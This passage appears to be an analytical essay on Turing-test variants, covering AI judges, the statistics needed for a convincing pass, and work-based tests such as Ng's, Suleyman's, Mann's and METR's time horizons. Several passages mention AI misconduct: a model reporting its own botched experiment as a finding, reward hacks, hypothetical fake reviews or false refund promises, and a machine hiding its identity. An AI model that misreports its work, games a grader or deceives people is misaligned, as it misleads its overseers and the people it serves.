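In 1996 Stuart Watt proposed an "inverse" Turing test, in which a machine is the judge and passes if it can tell people from machines as well as humans can. Hager and colleagues gave language models a version of this task in their transcript study. GPT-5.5 was right about 76% of the time, almost as often as Claude Opus 4.6, and both did far better than the original interrogators. Many other models did poorly, including Claude Haiku 4.5, which was right less than 50% of the time, and GPT-3.5, at 40%.

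Extra reasoning did not reliably help. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 63% of the time without it and 58% at the maximum setting. GPT-5.5 was almost as vulnerable to persona prompts as Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.5's accuracy fell from 93% against language models without a persona to 58% against those with one.

Machines have done worse than people in other settings. Li and colleagues asked nine AI models to judge spoken dialogues. The models averaged 45%, compared with 73% for people, and several called most of the dialogues human. In Di Maio and colleagues' group chats, the language models could take part in the conversation before judging, but they scored only 47% and called too many participants human. Both sets of models were weaker than the best judges in the transcript study, so these results may be a poor guide to what a leading model could do if it could question a witness for hours.

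An AI interrogator could be more patient and thorough than a person, asking hundreds of questions on subjects from tax law to organic chemistry and checking every answer. The studies of machine judges do not test this. They mostly measure how well a machine classifies text it did not elicit.

Organisers would also need to know why the machine reached its verdict, and its own explanation may be unreliable. Zhao and colleagues compared the reasons GPT-5 gave with the features that predicted its choices. It usually named features it had used, but sometimes got the direction of their effect wrong. For example, it said that a more detailed answer looked like AI, when it was actually more likely to judge such an answer human. People described their own use of such clues more accurately, though far from perfectly.

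### Ability or difference

In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5 could tell most of the AI answers from the human ones even though every answer had earned full marks for understanding the story. Its success as a judge therefore didn't depend on either side failing the task. Experts in AI would have the same advantage in a strict test. They would probably identify more machines than laypeople do, but many of their correct verdicts could be based on style alone.

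Their expertise is still useful, because someone who knows how models fail can also choose questions that expose weak reasoning. But the existing rules for an informed test count a correct identification the same whether the interrogator based it on a bad answer or on style.

A test more plausibly measures ability when the interrogators are specialists in a subject. They can set hard problems and recognise good answers, and imitating an ordinary person is no excuse for a machine's failure. But there is little evidence so far. The climbers mainly exposed a lack of bodily experience, the Dennett experts could not ask questions, and the programmer did not set a programming problem. Nobody seems to have run Feigenbaum's test with leading scientists and a current model.

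Organisers could get more from both kinds of expert by having AI experts help write the questions and specialists in each subject judge the answers. The judges would decide which witness was human and, separately, whose answers were better. If they identified the machine every time but rated its answers as highly as the human specialist witness's, the machine would fail under the ordinary pass rule, but the second verdict would show that it had matched the specialist on the questions asked.

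An editor could also rewrite both witnesses' answers in the same plain style before the judges saw them. This would hide many of the clues that frequent users rely on. The editor would have to be a careful human with no knowledge of the subject, since an expert or another AI might correct the witnesses' mistakes.

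## How many trials a convincing pass needs

A few verdicts are enough to show that a machine fails badly. If interrogators are right 97% of the time, as they were in the New Zealand games, five games will usually produce five correct verdicts. People who were guessing would get all five right only once in 32 attempts. A pass needs far more evidence, because the organiser has to show that interrogators find no difference between the witnesses, and they will also find none if they are careless or play too few games.

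Hayes and Ford (1995), in *Turing Test Considered Harmful*, saw a basic design flaw in a test that a machine passes when the judge detects no difference. Psychology students learn early never to design an experiment to detect nothing, because nobody can say how hard the experimenter should have looked. A pass could mean that the machine is intelligent, or that the judge failed to ask "sufficiently telling questions". Hayes and Ford also thought the game could measure only complete success, since a man pretending to be a woman would almost always lose if he failed to seem feminine in 10% of what he said.

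Win rates can measure partial success in short games, since ELIZA won 17% of the fifteen-minute games and LLaMA won 56%. The claim that they can't was too pessimistic about short games, but it may well hold for two-hour games, in which expert interrogators might catch a machine with small flaws almost as often as one with large flaws.

The three-party study counted a win rate not significantly below 50% as a pass, which makes the problem worse because it favours small experiments. Among online workers, GPT-4.5 without a persona won 32 of 76 games (42%) and passed. The same win rate over about 110 games would have failed. Jones and Bergen did not treat this as a robust pass, because the model did clearly worse with students. But an organiser who wanted a machine to pass under this rule could stop the experiment early.

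### What the ELIZA check rules out

In their 2024 experiment, Jones and Bergen guarded against careless interrogators by deciding beforehand that GPT-4 could pass only if interrogators also identified ELIZA as a machine. The interrogators did so, as ELIZA's true win rate probably lay between 15% and 31%, compared with 44% to 63% for GPT-4.

But ELIZA is very easy to catch. The table lists roughly how many games an experiment needs for an 80% chance of showing that a machine's win rate is below 50%, using a one-sided test at the 5% level.

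| True win rate | Games needed |
| --- | --- |
| 17%, like ELIZA's in the longer games | 13 |
| 40% | 150 |
| 45% | 620 |

An experiment with 50 games would almost certainly expose ELIZA but would probably fail to expose a machine that wins 40% of the time. Catching ELIZA is also weak evidence that the interrogators ask good questions, because small talk is enough to expose it. The same interrogators might not be able to find a weakness in a language model's reasoning.

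Jones and Bergen acknowledge that a critic could always demand a more challenging comparison. A good comparison for a strict test might be a strong language model with a known defect, such as a poor grasp of the interrogators' own subject. If the interrogators missed the defect, their failure to identify the machine being tested would mean much less.

### How precise the published results are

Giunti defines the criterion for passing as a probability, which experimental results can only estimate. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of probabilities that fit the results reasonably well. For a proportion *p* observed in *n* games, it is approximately *p* ± 1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

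The last column of the table gives the smallest margin around 50% that the results support, calculated as the distance of *p* from 50% plus 1.645 standard errors. The method comes from *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a paper about what language models can report about their own computation.

| Result | Count | 95% interval | Smallest margin around 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 wins, fifteen minutes | 89 of 150 | 51% to 67% | 16 points |
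| LLaMA wins, fifteen minutes | 84 of 151 | 48% to 64% | 12 points |
| LLaMA wins, five minutes, students | 49 of 108 | 36% to 55% | 13 points |
| Correct verdicts about GPT-5.2, in Finnish | 17 of 36 | 31% to 64% | 16 points |

GPT-5's interval narrowly excludes 50%, so these interrogators were probably worse than chance at identifying it. The interval also excludes the 73% that GPT-4.5 achieved in the shorter games. But it applies only to interrogators and games like these, so more time or better questions could still have a large effect.

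The Finnish interval excludes the 97% accuracy of the New Zealand interrogators, but the Finnish judges could still be considerably better than chance. If their true accuracy were 60%, an experiment of this size would fail to distinguish it from chance about three times in four. Leaving out the three undecided verdicts hardly helps, because the interval for 17 of 33 runs from 34% to 69%.

The verdicts the Finnish judges gave after each question are more informative. Segersven and Henttonen gave every judge one average score, so judges who asked more questions did not count more than the others. On a scale from −1 (always wrong) to 1 (always right), the mean was −0.03 and the standard deviation 0.53. If an undecided verdict counts as half right, this corresponds to an accuracy between about 40% and 58%. Collecting several verdicts from each judge therefore made the estimate more precise, although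 a quarter of these verdicts were undecided, which pulls the average towards chance.

### Showing that a difference is small

An ordinary significance test determines whether the results contradict the assumption that there is no difference, whereas an equivalence test starts by assuming a difference large enough to matter. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) describes the standard procedure, called two one-sided tests. The experimenter fixes a margin δ before the experiment. One test must reject the possibility that the difference is −δ or lower, and the other must reject the possibility that it is δ or higher. Under this procedure, playing too few games makes a pass harder to obtain.

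For a Turing test, the organiser might try to show that interrogator accuracy is between 40% and 60%. If the true accuracy is exactly 50%, the number of verdicts needed for a 5% error rate and an 80% chance of success is

*n* = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 0.25 / 0.10² ≈ 214.

The number of trials needed rises steeply as the margin shrinks. The hours below are based on an interrogator questioning two witnesses for two hours each before giving a verdict.

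| Margin around 50% | Verdicts | Interrogator hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 points | 54 | 220 |
| 15 points | 95 | 380 |
| 10 points | 214 | 860 |
| 5 points | 856 | 3,420 |

Even these figures are optimistic, because judges are unlikely to be exactly 50% accurate, even against a good imitation. If their true accuracy is 53%, showing that it is within 10 points of chance takes about 314 verdicts.

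Choosing the margin requires a judgement about what matters, and an organiser who chose it after seeing the results could make almost any machine pass. Reporting the smallest margin the results support, as in the table of published results, avoids that choice and suits a research paper. A milestone needs a margin fixed in advance, so that people know what would count as a pass.

*BEAGLE* (2026), a paper about software that simulates students' work, used an equivalence test in a Turing-style experiment. Seventy-one people gave 852 verdicts on whether work came from a real student or the software, and 52.8% were correct. The researchers used a statistic called *d′*, which is 0 for guessing, to measure how well people told the two apart. They set a margin of 0.3, equivalent to about 56% accuracy for an unbiased judge. The observed *d′* was 0.15, and the equivalence test succeeded with p = 0.038.

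That success is fragile. The published standard error matches that of 852 independent verdicts, but each person gave twelve on average. If some people were slightly better judges than others, so that verdicts from the same person had a correlation of just 0.02, the p-value would rise above 0.05.

Equivalence testing also doesn't guard against careless interrogators. If they all decided by coin toss, 214 verdicts would have an 80% chance of appearing to show that the machine was indistinguishable from a person. An organiser therefore needs both the equivalence test and a comparison machine that attentive interrogators should identify as a machine.

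### When one demonstration is enough

Most written rules for strict tests involve far fewer than 214 verdicts. If a machine must fool at least two of three judges, and each judge independently has a probability *q* of being fooled, its chance of passing is 3*q*²(1 − *q*) + *q*³ = 3*q*² − 2*q*³.

| Chance of fooling each judge | Passes one attempt | Passes at least once in five |
| --- | --- | --- |
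| 10% | 3% | 13% |
| 20% | 10% | 42% |
| 30% | 22% | 70% |
| 50% | 50% | 97% |

If a pass requires convincing at least two of three judges, a machine that judges catch 70% of the time would pass about one attempt in five, and would more likely than not pass at least once in five attempts. Small panels also lead to real people failing the test. Interrogators in two-party games have judged real people human only about 70% of the time, and at that rate a real person would fail to convince two of three judges in 22% of attempts.

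The Kurzweil–Kapor wager has a second condition, the median ranking, which lowers the chance of a lucky pass by an amount that depends on how judges rank the other witnesses. The chance also depends heavily on how the organisers combine a session's trials, which *A Wager on the Turing Test* does not specify. Based on the judges' labels alone, a machine with *q* = 0.3 has a 52% chance of passing at least one of three trials, a 12% chance of passing at least two and a 1% chance of passing all three. If Kurzweil also calls two early sessions, the chance of passing at least one of nine trials rises to 89%, again without the ranking condition.

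The Metaculus questions are more exposed to luck in one respect, because a machine can fail earlier attempts and still qualify with one successful demonstration. Barnett's long, informed, adversarial test requires votes from only half the judges and sets no minimum number of judges. If each judge has a 30% chance of rating the machine above enough of the human witnesses, the machine passes 51% of the time with two judges, 22% with three, 15% with ten and 2% with thirty. Metaculus's administrators could reject a two-judge test as badly designed, but the written rule leaves that decision to them.

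Several companies may also try many models and prompts and publish only the successes. If 20 machines each have a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. In 2023, after testing dozens of model and prompt combinations, Jones and Bergen planned to register the systems and criteria before their next experiment and to correct for multiple comparisons. Organisers of a strict test could go further by announcing every attempt beforehand and pooling all the verdicts, which would also suit Kabbach's reading of the "average interrogator".

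### Chance, 70% or the human game

The number of verdicts needed also depends on the pass mark. The figures below assume that interrogators' true accuracy is 50%, with the same 5% error rate and 80% chance of success as before.

| Pass mark | What the organiser must show | Verdicts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Turing's forecast | Accuracy is below 70% | 39 |
| Chance, one-sided | Accuracy is below 60% | 155 |
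| Chance, two-sided | Accuracy is between 40% and 60% | 214 |
| Turing's human game | Accuracy is within 10 points of accuracy in the human game | 428 in each game |

The 70% mark takes few trials to test because it is lenient. Interrogators correctly identified GPT-4.5 without a persona in 65% of games, so it would narrowly meet the mark even though they could clearly tell it from a person. Jones and Bergen consider the corresponding 30% win rate arbitrary and prefer 50%, because interrogators then do no better than chance.

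Rahimov and colleagues hold that a machine should never do better than 50%, which would make GPT-4.5's 73% win rate with a persona a failure. Jones and Bergen see a statistical advantage in requiring a win rate above 50%, because showing it means rejecting a null hypothesis instead of confirming one. This one-sided rule is more sensible for a milestone of general intelligence, as there is little reason to fail a machine for being too convincing. GPT-5 and LLaMA meet it in the fifteen-minute games, but LLaMA does not meet it with students, and the Finnish final verdicts narrowly miss it.

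A pass mark set by Turing's human game needs the most trials because the human result is uncertain as well as the machine's. Interrogators were right in 43% of Temtsin and colleagues' man-and-woman games. If an organiser used that figure as the exact pass mark, a machine that no one could tell from a person would fail, because interrogators would be right about it half the time. With only 37 games of each kind, even identical results for the machine and the men would have shown their success rates to be equal only to within 19 percentage points.

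The human game partly accounts for poor interrogators, but a good comparison machine tests them more directly, because they are looking for the same kind of difference as in the main games. Comparing results with chance, using a preset margin, is probably better for anyone who can run only one large set of games.

### Why strict tests tend to be small

Interrogators in the fifteen-minute study spent about 99 hours on 396 games. The same number of hours would yield fewer than 25 verdicts in a test that allows two hours per witness. A session of the Kurzweil–Kapor wager takes at least 72 hours and may produce only nine verdicts on the computer. Organisers who make each game stricter learn more from each verdict but can collect fewer verdicts in a fixed number of hours.

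Replacing many short games with a few long ones played by experts is reasonable if the machine fails. When interrogators are truly right 80% of the time, about 15 games are usually enough to show that they do better than chance. But if the machine does well, a few long games can look more impressive than hundreds of short ones while leaving a large difference between machine and human undetected.

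Repeated verdicts from the same expert add less information than verdicts from new experts. Suppose 20 experts give 11 verdicts each, and verdicts from the same expert have a correlation of 0.1. The usual correction divides the total by 1 + (11 − 1) × 0.1, so the 220 verdicts provide only as much information as about 110 independent ones. Experts would also learn the machine's habits from game to game, making later games stricter than earlier ones.

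Organisers could let the interrogator question both witnesses at once for two hours. That would cut the total for 214 verdicts from 860 hours to about 430, but each witness would get less attention. They could also decide in advance to stop early if the interrogators were clearly succeeding, so that only a promising machine would need the full set of games.

At an assumed $100 an hour, 860 hours of questioning would cost $86,000, plus the human witnesses' pay. That is a lot for a university experiment but very little for a company that wants to announce AGI, so such a company could not reasonably cite cost as a reason for offering only a few successful sessions as proof.

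## Tests that replace conversation with work

A company that paid for all 214 verdicts would still have shown only that its machine talks like a person. Some critics of the imitation game would rather give the machine a job and judge the results. Most of their proposals still compare the machine with a human, as Turing did, but they differ on whether it has to pass as one.

### Ng's remote worker

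The computer scientist Andrew Ng proposed the Turing-AGI Test in January 2026, in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*. The test subject, either a machine or a skilled professional, works on a computer with internet access, a browser and programs such as Zoom. A judge designs several days of work and does not reveal it to the subject beforehand. Ng compares this to employing a remote worker without a webcam. The machine passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

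Ng kept the judge's freedom to choose the questions, which he considers the best feature of Turing's test. Developers tune their models, at least indirectly, to any published set of problems, and a fixed set covers only a small part of intelligence. He dropped the requirement that the machine pass as human because he thinks the Loebner Prize rewarded simulated typing errors, perhaps more than intelligence. He also wanted to reduce hype, and would be pleased if every system failed. He wrote that businesses that promise AGI within a few quarters usually set a much lower bar for it, which misleads students choosing what to study and executives deciding what to fund.

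A surprise job makes it hard to prepare a machine for the test, but one job is thin evidence of generality. A machine that can do 60% of all computer-based jobs will pass a randomly chosen one 60% of the time. Ng does not say how many jobs a machine should face. If organisers drew jobs at random and the machine passed every one, the number needed for 95% confidence that it can do at least a share *s* of them would be ln 0.05 / ln *s*, rounded up:

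| Share of jobs the machine can do | Passes needed in a row |
| --- | --- |
| At least 50% | 5 |
| At least 80% | 14 |
| At least 90% | 29 |
| At least 95% | 59 |

In *The Batch*, a post on the forum of Ng's company DeepLearning.AI, a reader doubted that any job could be new enough. A judge has to build it from familiar tools and routines, which are also common in the training data of language models, so the machine might recombine old patterns without learning anything. But professionals also reuse old patterns. Someone who has worked in two call centres will pick up the software in a third much faster than a beginner. If AGI means the ability to do people's work, it matters little how the machine does it, and the reader agreed that a machine able to handle new blends of tasks would be very valuable.

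### A call-centre trial from training to verdict

Ng leaves the details of his call centre example open, so the ones below are invented.

On Monday, the judge reveals that the job is customer support for a fictional broadband company. The machine and the professional get the same manual, recordings of old calls and access to a customer database. On Tuesday, they take practice calls and a supervisor corrects their mistakes. From Wednesday to Friday, each takes 40 live calls a day. On Thursday morning, the supervisor changes the refund policy and mentions the change once, and the judge later checks whether Friday's calls follow the new policy.

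The judge listens to the recordings and marks each call as resolved or unresolved, using criteria fixed in advance. Suppose the professional resolves 96 of 120 calls (80%) and the machine resolves 90 (75%). The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from the machine being 15.5 percentage points worse to 5.5 points better, so the judge cannot yet say whether it did the work as well as the professional.

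The organisers must define "as well as" with a margin, just as they must for "indistinguishable". If they decide beforehand that the machine may be at most 10 percentage points worse, and both workers resolve 80% of calls on average, they need about 200 calls from each for an 80% chance of showing that the machine is within the margin. That takes only two more days. But this would compare the machine with only one professional, who might be the best or worst operator in the building. Ng's phrase "a skilled human" could mean either, so the organisers would do better to hire several professionals and compare the machine with their median.

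The resolution rate can also hide a serious mistake. An operator who resolves 80% of calls but gives a customer's address to a stranger has done worse than one who resolves 78% without such a mistake, so the judge needs a separate rule for serious errors.

Another difficulty is that some callers may hang up when they realise they are talking to a machine, which would then lose calls it could have handled. Instructing the machine to pass for human would bring back the deception that Ng wanted to avoid. The organisers could instead hire actors to play the customers and tell them that any operator might be a machine. The machine would still need to be patient and clear, but an employer would expect that of a person too.

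### Suleyman's million dollars

Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind, dropped the human competitor in *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million* (2023). He would give a machine $100,000 and the instruction to "make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months". It would have to research and design products, deal with manufacturers, negotiate contracts and run the marketing. People could approve certain steps, open a bank account and sign documents.

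Suleyman did not offer this as a test for AGI. He wanted to know what a machine could do in the world, not whether it was "intelligent as such". He called a system that could pass "artificial capable intelligence" and expected it to arrive long before AGI. He thought there should be a discussion, and probably a pause, before anyone released such a system.

Shin (2023), in *The Turing test for measuring A.I. intelligence is outdated*, reported that he expected a pass within two years, or by mid-2025. In October 2025, forecasters thought a pass by 2030 was unlikely, so they evidently did not know of one.

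The test uses market results as its score, which avoids disputes about quality but leaves some about accounting. If "make $1 million" refers to sales, a shop could pass without any profit by selling $100,000 of goods at cost, restocking, and repeating this until its sales reached $1 million. If it refers to money in the bank, almost every competent shopkeeper would fail.

Luck is a bigger problem. A gambler who makes only fair bets can turn $100,000 into $1 million up to one time in ten. A machine with no business sense could take a similar risk in online retail by spending everything on one fashionable product. Developers would therefore have to announce every attempt in advance, as in a strict Turing test.

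The test's difficulty also changes with the market. If many companies owned machines that could spot a profitable product, they would compete for the same customers and the easy profits would disappear, so a later machine might fail even if it were as capable as the first one that passed. Testers could correct for market conditions and some of the luck by giving a group of experienced human traders the same stake at the same time and comparing median profits.

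### Mann's trial period

Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, described an "economic Turing test" on Lenny Rachitsky's podcast in 2025. An employer takes on a worker for a particular job for one to three months. If the employer then decides to hire the worker, and it turns out to be a machine, the machine has passed for that role. Mann would extend the test to a basket of jobs weighted by pay. Once machines could pass for about half of the basket, he would say that transformative AI, a term he prefers to AGI, had arrived.

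A trial of this length would test memory, reliability and the ability to learn from a manager. But Mann's version needs more concealment than Ng's, because the worker can only "turn out" to be a machine if the employer did not know. The machine might have to keep up a false identity among colleagues for three months, far longer than any strict Turing test, although the colleagues would not be trying to expose it. An organiser could remove most of the deception by telling employers at the start that some of the workers are machines and asking them to judge only the work.

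Weighting by pay is also more sensible for measuring economic effects than for measuring how general a machine is. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) reports about 1.7 million software engineering jobs in the United States, with median pay of $133,000, and about 350,000 writing jobs, with median pay of around $70,000. If the medians are close to the averages, software engineering would count about nine times as much as writing. A machine that programmed very well but wrote dull prose would therefore do well in Mann's basket.

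### Robots in the home

Stevan Harnad's Total Turing Test extends the imitation game to everything a person can do with a body. In a 1991 paper, Harnad described Turing's version as a test of a pen pal. He accepted Searle's argument that a machine could pass it without understanding anything, but thought a robot could give its words meaning by seeing and handling the things they refer to. Anyone who deals with the robot is a judge. Harnad wanted to know when we would have no better reason to doubt that a robot has a mind than to doubt that a neighbour does. Imitation is therefore essential, and a robot that nursed patients superbly but in an obviously mechanical way would fail.

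The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *[FoR&AI] Steps Toward Super Intelligence II, Beyond the Turing Test*, would judge a robot by how well it looks after an elderly man while living with him for ten or twenty years. It has to recognise his relatives, work out what he means when he can no longer find the right noun, and lift him out of bed without hurting him. If it notices that his pyjamas are wet and he asks it not to tell his children or his doctor, it must decide whether to respect his wishes.

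Brooks also describes a test in which a machine without a body plans a hospital's dialysis ward as if nobody had ever built one. The machine would specify the layout, equipment and staffing, then discuss its reasons with the client. The task is a good answer to the worry that every job resembles something in the training data, but it would be hard to grade because nobody would know whether patients liked the ward until it opened.

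Both of Brooks's machines need to understand people, but neither has to pass for human. The care robot should be able to predict what will annoy its owner. Such annoyance is close to the kind of unconscious reaction that French wanted to test, but a rough prediction would be enough.

| Proposal | Judge | Pass | Does imitation matter? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ng | Whoever designs the job | Works as well as a skilled human | No, unless customers object to machines |
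| Suleyman | The market | Turns $100,000 into $1 million in a few months | No |
| Mann | An employer, after one to three months | The employer decides to hire it | Yes, because the employer must not know |
| Harnad | Anyone who deals with the robot | People cannot tell its abilities from a person's | Yes, in speech and physical action |
| Brooks | The client or the person receiving care | Works as well as one could expect of a person | No, but it must understand people |

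### One employer's own work

Nobody seems to have run any of these tests in full. The research group Epoch AI has done something similar to Ng's test by giving models its own employees' work.

In February 2026, the researcher Anson Ho tried to get AI to do three tasks from his job, spending 30 to 60 minutes on each. Claude Code rebuilt an interactive website for an economic model with more than 40 parameters, but many of the rebuilt version's predictions were far from the original's. Claude Opus 4.5 drafted an article, but after about 40 comments over two rounds, the draft still had so many small errors that Ho preferred to start again. ChatGPT Atlas copied an article onto the publishing site Substack but made up the footnotes. Ho thought there was an even chance that AI would manage the website by late 2027, the copying by mid-2028 and the article by about the end of 2028.

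Epoch AI then made the exercise more systematic by giving six models a set of 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each task has a rubric listing what Epoch AI expects of an employee's work, and a score of 100% means that Epoch AI would be happy to leave the task to the model (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra came top in October with 65%.

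Hong and colleagues would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision, so a score of 65% does not mean that a model finished 65% of the tasks. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then reported this as an important finding about the models. A conversation might not have revealed this weakness, because GPT-6 Astra might have given an excellent answer if an interrogator had asked it how to design an experiment.

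In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported results for six models, including newer ones. None met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch AI's index of ordinary benchmarks. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, so they would make poor judges in a test like Ng's.

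These weaknesses are real and have little to do with whether a model sounds human. But "none on any task" is slightly misleading, because Epoch AI removes tasks that AI has mastered. It dropped a basic chart-making task after Fable 5.1 began producing an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and now partly automates that work. If organisers keep removing tasks that machines pass, the remaining ones will always make machines look bad.

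The employee standard is also demanding. A worker who meets each of 20 requirements 98% of the time will meet all 20 on only about two tasks in three. To apply Ng's rule, Epoch AI would have to grade its own staff on the same tasks, preferably without telling the graders whose work they were reading.

The result also depends on which human the AI is compared with. Two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor, but not as well as an employee. Ng's professional, who learns a job on Monday and does it by Wednesday, is more like the contractor, so the two models might have passed Ng's test on that one task.

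A simulation reported in December is closer to Ng's format. According to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026), 18 models worked through simulated nine-hour days in which their responsibilities changed and they had to follow an organisation's rules. Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 models completed fewer than 20%. If the results for each day were independent, Fable 5.2 would complete all five days of a working week about 16% of the time. Ng's pass mark is human performance rather than perfection, so whether 16% is bad depends on how often a skilled person would do the same.

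### Tasks that take a person 27 hours

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, compares machines with people using the time people take to complete tasks. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It usually defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. It then runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

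*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Twenty-seven hours is more than three working days, so the best models can now do some work of the length Ng had in mind.

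But most jobs require a worker to succeed more than half the time. Suppose, for illustration, that halving the length of a task doubles the odds of success. A model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would then succeed 80% of the time on tasks of just under seven hours, and 99% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes. METR does not publish 99% horizons because it would need many more short tasks to measure them.

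The 50% success rate is also an average over tasks that vary greatly in difficulty for AI. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. For a test of generality, the tasks it always failed matter more than the average.

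The lengths of these horizons are uncertain. In January, METR (2026) said it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its earlier collection, and had estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every alternative analysis, but the horizons were much less stable. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

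The same proportional increase in task length can add different amounts of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were all about equally hard for AI. Progressing from three-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

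METR warns that an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI could automate all jobs. Its tasks come with clear instructions and success criteria, while most jobs involve other people and results that a computer cannot score. Its human testers also have as little background knowledge as a new contractor. The November update included some tasks that depend on judgement, and models did worse on them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

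Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap between benchmarks and real work is enormous. He compares horizons at an 80% success rate, using data that OpenAI and Google published about their own research. His benchmark figures are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's for the same models. But he extrapolated the benchmark figures from a different index rather than taking them from METR's measurements, and real workloads may include requests that nobody could fulfil. The direction of the gap agrees with Epoch AI's results, but its size is very uncertain.

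### Paying for the work and choosing it

Except for Mann's and Harnad's, these tests give developers no reason to train a machine to hide that it is a machine. But they can still reward other kinds of dishonesty. A call-centre machine could raise its satisfaction scores by promising refunds the company will never pay, and a machine running Suleyman's shop could buy fake reviews. METR already has people check suspicious runs for "reward hacks", in which a model gets a good score by exploiting the grading instead of doing the task. A judge who only looked at results would miss many of these hacks.

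Work is also expensive to test. Showing that a machine can do at least 90% of computer-based jobs would require testing it on 29 jobs, even if it never failed. If five professionals spent a 40-hour week on each job at $100 an hour, their pay alone would come to $580,000. Judges, supervisors and callers would add to the cost. Few universities could afford it, so the companies whose machines are being tested might end up paying.

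The choice of jobs in the pool can also determine the result. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) criticise work benchmarks that choose fields by their share of the economy. Their own benchmark has 206 tasks in 11 fields where they expect AI to matter most, such as chip design and quantitative trading, and deliberately excludes government and real estate. This selection is reasonable for tracking the most advanced models, but an AGI test that used it would omit much of the work people do.

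Even a broad pool of computer tasks omits much of the work people do. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI by a definition that covers only intellectual tasks done on a computer. He notes that this definition excludes most jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many.

Employers' decisions are a poor test of ability. On GDPval, OpenAI's collection of realistic job tasks, GPT-5.2 matched industry experts, yet Epoch AI wrote in February that the economic effects of AI remained muted. AI may be unable to do messy parts of the jobs that the benchmark left out, but companies also take time to reorganise, worry about liability and compare prices. Kan and colleagues say that Fable 5.2 already costs too much for many tasks. An employer might reject a machine that can do such a task perfectly and replace thousands of people with a cheaper, worse one.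 Price could affect the result of Mann's test in this way unless the employer pays every worker the same during the trial. Ng's test mostly avoids the problem because the judge compares only the work.
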